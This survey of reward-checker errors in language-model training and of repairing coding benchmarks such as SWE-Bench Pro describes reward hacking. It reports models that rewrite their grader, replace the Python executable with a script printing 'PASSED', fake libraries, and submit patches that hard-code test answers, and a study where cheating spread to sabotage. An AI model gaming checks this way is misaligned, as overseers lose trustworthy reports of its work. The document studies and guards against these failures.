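Suppose the checker's errors are random, so that an answer's chance of passing depends only on whether it is right. Right answers then receive an average reward of *a*, the chance that correct work passes, and wrong answers receive *f*, the false-pass rate. Subtracting the group's average from each reward doesn't change the gap between them, *a* − *f*, or *J*. A checker that passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones still favours right answers, but the gap is 0.2, compared with 1 for a perfect checker.

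After the division by the standard deviation σ, the gap is *J*/σ. Rad and colleagues use this to calculate how the chance *p* of a wrong answer changes during training:

rate of change of *p* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)².

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The other factors can't be negative, so the sign of *J* determines the direction:

- If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, however noisy the checker is.
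- If *J* is zero, *p* has no tendency to move in either direction.
- If *J* is negative, wrong answers earn more than right ones and eventually take over.

The formula also shows that the model can't learn from a question it never answers correctly, because the rate of change is zero if *p* is 1.

By this theory, random errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long if *J* is 0.5. The delay can be much longer near the end of training. With a perfect checker, cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 eventually takes ten times as many steps. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many, because by then most of the rejected answers are correct.

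In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with a small Qwen model and Python tasks, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But *J* alone didn't determine the result. At *J* = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

The standard deviation may explain part of this difference. A checker that passes 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.3, as does one that passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. When nearly all answers are wrong, *J*/σ is about 1 for the first checker and about 0.6 for the second, so the model initially learns more slowly from the second.

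### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a related method to train Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions, so that wrong answers passed and right ones failed.

When rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. *J* was only 0.2 overall and −1 on the reversed questions, but the skills the model learned from the other 60% evidently carried over. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50% of questions, where *J* is zero.

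Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell to 0% on MATH-500 when trained the same way, with rewards reversed on 30% of questions. *J* was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the result to Llama's weaker reasoning and claim robustness only for models that already reason well.

Another of their experiments suggests that Qwen's gains depended little on whether the rewards were right. They rewarded the model for using stock phrases common in good reasoning, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, but later declined because the model kept reconsidering until it ran out of space.

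Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen model made its unusual gains on MATH-500 mainly because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Researchers still dispute the explanation, but a high score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a Qwen model learned from noisy rewards.

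In other experiments, reward errors did more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing the rewards of all answers to a question, for up to 15% of questions, lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues expected this choice to make little difference to the final result. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study stopped after a fixed amount of training and penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the theory no longer predicts that longer training fully makes up for the errors.

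### Errors that don't transfer between tasks

A real test suite doesn't make random errors, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

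The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Both models were graded on the new tasks with the extra tests, which should if anything have favoured the model trained with such tests.

Zhang also audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Some of the others failed only because of peculiarities in the extra tests. The weak original tests therefore rewarded bad code, but not in all 2,821 cases.

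The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false passes was already at its long-run level in the first steps of training and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the training length. The untrained model also wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. A likely reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one task. A program that doesn't handle negative numbers may pass the tests for one exercise, but the same omission gets no reward on an exercise whose tests include them.

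Zhang found similar patterns in two other small models but made no claim about larger models, longer training or harder tasks. On long tasks, a model might discover a weakness that many test suites share.

Errors tied to individual questions can also do harm, because they can reinforce mistakes the model already makes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

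### False passes the model can learn to produce

A checker's weakness does the most harm when it affects many questions and the model can exploit it by changing how it answers. Suppose a checker passes every right answer, but also any wrong answer that has some irrelevant feature. Before training, 1% of the model's answers have this feature, and the model is right half the time with or without it. The checker therefore passes only 1% of wrong answers, so *J*, the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, is 0.99.

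But answers with the feature always pass, while the others pass only half the time. Training therefore makes the feature more common, and more wrong answers pass. Once every answer has the feature, everything passes and *J* is zero. The theory of random errors can't predict this from the initial *J*, because the error rate changes as the model's answers change.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of several decimal numbers, which a program can always solve correctly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with an exact checker and with versions of it that had particular errors added.

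| Error added to the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer with a harmless feature | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer with a feature tied to a bad method | falls almost to zero |

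The model recovered from the false rejections by avoiding the rejected format. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-pass rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward did not push the model toward more exact answers.

The last two rows differ only in the feature. In the first case, the model added the feature to otherwise ordinary working, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker. In the second, the feature came with answers that the model made up instead of calculating, and accuracy ended at 0.6%.

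Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how common a feature was at the start and how much extra reward answers got for having it. When the checker accepted a feature only half the time, the extra reward was too small, so the model didn't exploit it.

Training against ordinary checkers has produced similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted responses that were little more than a stock opening. When a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were that opening. Training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model wrote nothing. In a coding environment where the model could change the program that graded it, the model ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and actually solving 1.2% of the problems.

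But models don't always find such a weakness. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In the same study, six models first learned from another model's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

### Does the structure of an error matter more than its rate?

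Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error a checker makes affects training more than how often it errs. The cleanest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who found that a model's accuracy leveled off when the checker accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one, but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker had the lower error rate. This may be because aiming for the exact answer is still safest when the errors are on both sides, but aiming slightly toward the errors is safer when they are all on one side.

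Among errors of the same kind, the error rate still matters. Reversing 40% of the rewards slowed Qwen's learning, and reversing 50% stopped it. The wrong references in Zhu and Kang's study did more damage as their number increased. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A high error rate can therefore do harm even when the errors look random.

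The conclusion is also hard to apply before training. Gupta and Joshi call a false pass exploitable if the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. If developers learn this only by watching the model exploit the error, they can explain a collapse only after it happens. Egashira and colleagues' two measurements help, but developers have to know which feature to measure.

Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, sometimes alongside others. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. They found no training studies in which a checker graded agents on long tasks. The conclusion is well supported for small models that Egashira and colleagues could observe closely,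 but applying it to a coding agent that works for hours is an extrapolation.

### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the error rates, the training program can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − *f*)/*J*,

which is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to one answer at a time. Suppose the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so *J* is 0.7. A pass then counts as about 1.29 and a fail as about −0.14. Right answers pass 80% of the time and average exactly 1, while wrong ones average exactly 0.

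The *forward correction* needs only the false-rejection rate, here 0.2. It gives each pass a weight of 0.2 and each fail a weight of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely and on average moves the model in the same direction as a perfect checker would. Both corrections must skip the usual subtraction and division within each group, because those steps would cancel them.

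Cai and colleagues tried the corrections with artificial errors that depended partly on the answer's format. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3 |
| Uncorrected rewards | 17.6 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 |

The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimated its false-rejection rate during training by having TinyV recheck a sample of the rejected answers. With the forward correction, four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the uncorrected rule checker. All four scored lower with a language-model judge used directly as the reward than with the rule checker.

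Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, the backward correction becomes unstable when *J* is small, and it performed worse in their tests when they overestimated the error rates. The forward correction was less sensitive to such mistakes. But both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references, even when it used the true error rates.

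Nobody has tested either correction against false passes that a model can learn to produce, and there is good reason to doubt that either would work. In the example above, the backward correction gives every pass a reward of 1.29. A wrong answer that always passes would earn 1.29, while a right answer would average only 1 because the checker sometimes rejects it.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

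Rewarding false passes can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat, through prompts or additional training documents, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

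Ordinary safety training in a chat format made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to the other misbehaviour. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training also worked.

This result may not apply to every false pass. Zhang points out that the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests looked like honest attempts rather than cheating. However, Zhang didn't test whether rewarding those programs affects other behaviour.

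### What a pass means after training

The checker in the earlier examples passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds of being right by 9.5. If a model learns to make its wrong answers pass 95% of the time too, that factor falls to 1, and a pass is no longer evidence that an answer is right, even though the checker hasn't changed. A developer who sees the pass rate climb during training can't tell from that whether the model is getting better at the task or only at passing the checker.

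Training doesn't always have this effect. Zhang's models improved at programming even though they were trained against weak tests. But Zhang could show this only by using other tests, on tasks outside the training set. A pass from the training checker isn't independent evidence, because the model was trained to pass it. Likewise, rerunning old tests on a program that someone has debugged against them doesn't give a valid bound on its failure rate.

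A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard. The second checker also becomes less independent if a developer uses it to choose which version of the model to keep, because versions that happen to exploit its errors are more likely to be chosen.

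## How is a weak checker repaired, and how is the repair checked?

OpenAI stopped recommending the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. In October, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. The team repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The work took 23 software engineers 404 hours.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies its written instruction passes the hidden tests and every other solution fails. After two preliminary rounds of fixes, the team proceeded as follows:

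1. Two automated audits flagged 200 tasks. In one, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything. In the other, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure.
2. Engineers decided whether each flag was right. If a test checked something that nobody had put in the instruction, they added it. If the tests themselves were at fault, they usually discarded the task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks.
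3. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from each edited instruction. The team accepted the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
4. To grade an agent, the new set-up saves its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there.

A final review then changed 340 more tasks, in most cases only their grading files.

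One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, agents used the name of its folder, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the reference patch removes the ending, so running the reference patch could not have revealed the problem. None of the agents had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems in the comparison solved it after the engineers added to the instruction that the ending should be removed.

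The fresh copy matters because the original grader ran in the environment the agent had just used. An agent could leave the source code alone, replace the Python executable with a script that prints "PASSED", and get full marks. Some agents that couldn't download a software library faked one outside their patch, so their work passed in their own environment but failed in the fresh copy. A fake library inside the patch would still carry over to the fresh copy, so the team also searches patches for signs of one.

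The table shows what was wrong with the 480 tasks that the team repaired or discarded, with each task counted once.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading script or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
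| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first three defects make correct work fail, and they account for 403 of the 480 tasks. That total may overstate the number of false rejections, because many of the 228 script repairs only stopped the grader from running tests that didn't count. Another 34 tasks had insufficient tests. In one, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything passed. The team discarded 33 of the 34 because the engineers didn't write new tests.

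### Wrong patches that still passed

Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to look for wrong patches that would pass the tests in 100 of the 642 repaired tasks. The model tried each task twice, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with the tests as well. It found such a patch for 23 tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries, but instead looked up the answers in a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two that were in the tests.

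Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the reference passes. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but the checks were inconclusive about whether it was wrong. The 95% interval for the 23% is about 16% to 32%. More attempts or a stronger attacker would probably find more wrong patches. Models made all the judgements about which patches were wrong.

The repair missed these gaps because most of its steps were checks for false rejections. An audit of failed runs can't find a wrong patch that passes. The second engineer's solution shows that an honest attempt can pass, but it is little evidence of whether a dishonest or careless one would fail. The team also reports that at least one leading system solved every task and takes this to confirm that all the tasks are solvable, but a wrong patch that passed would count as a solution too. The reference passed every task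 and an empty patch failed every one, as they should, but nobody had submitted patches that were wrong in less obvious ways.

### New tests can be wrong too

The natural remedy is to write a test that rejects each known wrong patch. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the tests. Of the 105 new tests that ran properly on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it.

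Rajan examined six such failures and found an ordinary bug in each test. One test, for the Django task about *escape*, required the function to turn codes back into characters, which is the opposite of what it does. Another test passed the same argument to a function twice, which causes an error in any version of the program.

A language model then read each test and judged whether the test would block the wrong patch it was written for. Over four runs, the model gave 92 positive verdicts, and Rajan could check 61 of them by running the tests.

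| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference, failed on the wrong patch | 31 |
| Passed on both | 16 |
| Failed on the reference | 14 |

The judge was therefore wrong in 30 of the 61 cases. Before judging, three of the runs discarded tests that failed on the reference. This filter prevented the third kind of result, but 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check in those runs were still wrong. In the run without the filter, the judge marked 7 tasks as repaired, but only 1 was.

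The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and claimed that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired. Rajan has since corrected this, but Gupta and Joshi still repeat the old figure in their survey.

A repair test should pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch, because a test that fails on the reference rejects work that people have accepted as correct, and one that passes on the wrong patch doesn't block it. Someone should run the test to confirm both results. If the test can run, a judge's opinion is unnecessary. A test that crashes or that the script skips hasn't met the rule.

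The script that runs the tests can also be wrong. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch it could, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Another step read its patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 were not the ones Rajan had verified. Neither mistake produced an error message. A script should stop if a patch doesn't apply in full.

With stricter checks, Rajan later obtained tests that met the rule for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith training data and for all 23 hacked V2 tasks.

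Another check is to grade the same patches before and after a repair, so that any change in the verdict must come from the tests. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), which presents coding tasks in less common programming languages, gives two examples. In one task, three patches that did what the issue asked failed the old tests but pass the repaired ones. In the other, a wrong patch passed the old tests, which checked only some of the error types the task covered.

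### Correct solutions unlike the reference

A test can meet this rule and still reject other correct solutions, like the SWE-ABS tests that depended on details of the reference fix.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how common this is. They had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran the tests on a large collection of patches, with about 45 correct and 89 wrong ones per issue on average. The tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol gave these results:

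| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Issues where the tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference | 59.3% |
| Wrong patches rejected, on average | 88.6% |
| Correct patches accepted, on average | 50.2% |
| Issues where the tests judge the original code, the reference and every patch correctly | 9.2% |

The last figure is low partly because one mistake in well over a hundred verdicts is enough to fail an issue. Lu and colleagues also count a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in those tests. But accepting only half of the correct patches is a serious problem for a developer who wants to filter patches with such tests. In one case, the tests for the web server Caddy required an error if a certain setting was empty. The issue didn't mention this requirement, but the reference happened to produce the error,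 and the tests rejected a correct patch that didn't.

Like saved outputs, tests written to match existing code can enforce its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of model-written tests did this when the code was faulty.

Finding false rejections requires correct solutions that differ from the reference. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such solutions to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks taken from real GitHub issues. They released the result in November as SWE-Gym-Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged check, an agent wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but deliberately differs from the reference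 in the suspicious detail. A task counted as flawed if the tests rejected the witness and the models considered it a reasonable solution.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) rejected a witness. The two models gave the same verdict on 963 of these and different verdicts on the other 128. In one disputed task, the issue reported a bug with arrays that have no dimensions, but the test also used the plain number 5. One model judged that this went beyond the issue, while the other judged that it followed from the cause given in the issue, which included an example with a plain number.

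Two of the researchers also labelled a sample by hand without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something that neither the issue nor the code determined, so the 55% may be somewhat too high. Among 30 checks that the models hadn't flagged, one researcher found three with this problem and the other found one.

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 of the flawed tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and 184 repairs passed all their checks. In one task, the issue asked for an error when someone removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. A small model solved the original task in none of eight attempts, and in seven of eight after the researchers added the wording to the issue. Across the repaired tasks they measured, the model succeeded in an average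 of 2.1 more attempts out of eight, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same.

They also wrote tests to catch wrong patches, using a stricter version of the rule. Each new test had to pass on the reference and on every other passing patch that they hadn't confirmed as wrong, and there had to be at least one such patch. The 493 new tests rejected 264 of 484 known wrong patches. They couldn't add tests for 81 tasks that had wrong patches, usually because they had no such second patch to try the tests on.

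This caution also lets some wrong patches through. On a task from the data library Pydantic, five of seven passing patches were wrong, and the researchers had a test for each. They discarded three of these tests because they also rejected another patch that only one model considered wrong, and a fourth because of a similar dispute. The remaining test catches one of the five wrong patches.

### Is a repair worth the cost?

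V2's 404 hours come to about 50 minutes of an engineer's time for each task repaired or discarded. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, but people checked only 105 items. The 404 hours are a modest amount of work for a benchmark that many companies use to choose a model, but similar human review would be very expensive for a training set with tens of thousands of tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the cheaper audit is worthwhile for training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 512 audited tasks and on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so most of the gain probably came from removing bad tasks.

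Adding the tests meant to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference to the scores. The tests may still have helped, because the benchmarks also accept some wrong patches and might not reveal an improvement.

One objection to publishing repaired tests is that developers can fit their models to the tests, either deliberately or accidentally, by training on web pages that contain them. The V2 team acknowledges that blocking internet access during an evaluation doesn't remove what a model memorised in training. A suite with an added test remains at least as strict, but once a model has learned the new test, passing it is weaker evidence that the patch is right.

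In the SWE-Gym experiment, training with the new tests fitted the model to them only slightly. In two runs, it passed them 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the researchers estimated for the model trained without them. However, the model trained with the tests never saw them and learned only from passes and failures. A developer who can read the tests could fit a model to them much more closely.

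Keeping tests private makes it harder to fit patches to them. Scale Labs describes two other, private sets of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, one from companies' proprietary code. But outsiders can't check private tests for the defects that affected most of the public ones. A reasonable compromise is to publish the repaired benchmark under a new version number and also write some tests after the patches have been submitted, as TestJack does, so that nobody can fit a patch to those tests.

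### What to report with a score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboards would have to publish what reviewers found, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what people did to prevent leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI estimated how much of SWE-Bench Pro was broken but didn't publish the labels for individual tasks, so others can't recalculate a score on the tasks OpenAI considered sound. Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect.

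Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, add that evaluators should record which tests a system could use while it worked and how they handled crashes, skipped tests and undecided cases. From these proposals and the failures above, a report of results should state at least:

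- the checker and its version, including its settings and the environment in which it ran;
- the standard for calling a pass or a rejection false, and who applied it;
- the false-pass and false-rejection rates, with intervals, on the outputs that the score covers;
- any deliberate search for wrong work that passes, including who or what searched, what they could see and how many attempts they made.

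Different searches for faults in a checker find different faults. Rajan had an agent look for shortcuts in 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, and the agent found none. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks and corrupted them, for example by scaling or shuffling the numbers. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table that was missing other required values. After the first search, it would have been true to report that no attack succeeded, but misleading without describing what the agent had tried.

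Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, with a 95% interval of 98.4% to 99.8%, but that interval doesn't account for errors by the checker. Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so false rejections can have lowered its score by at most 0.6 percentage points. False passes could have raised it by much more, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* doesn't estimate how many there were. Rajan's attack doesn't provide an estimate either, because Sonnet 5.5 was trying to write wrong patches. A reviewer could get one by inspecting a random sample of 100 of Opus 5's 638 passing patches. If all 100 were correct, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong passes would be about 3%.
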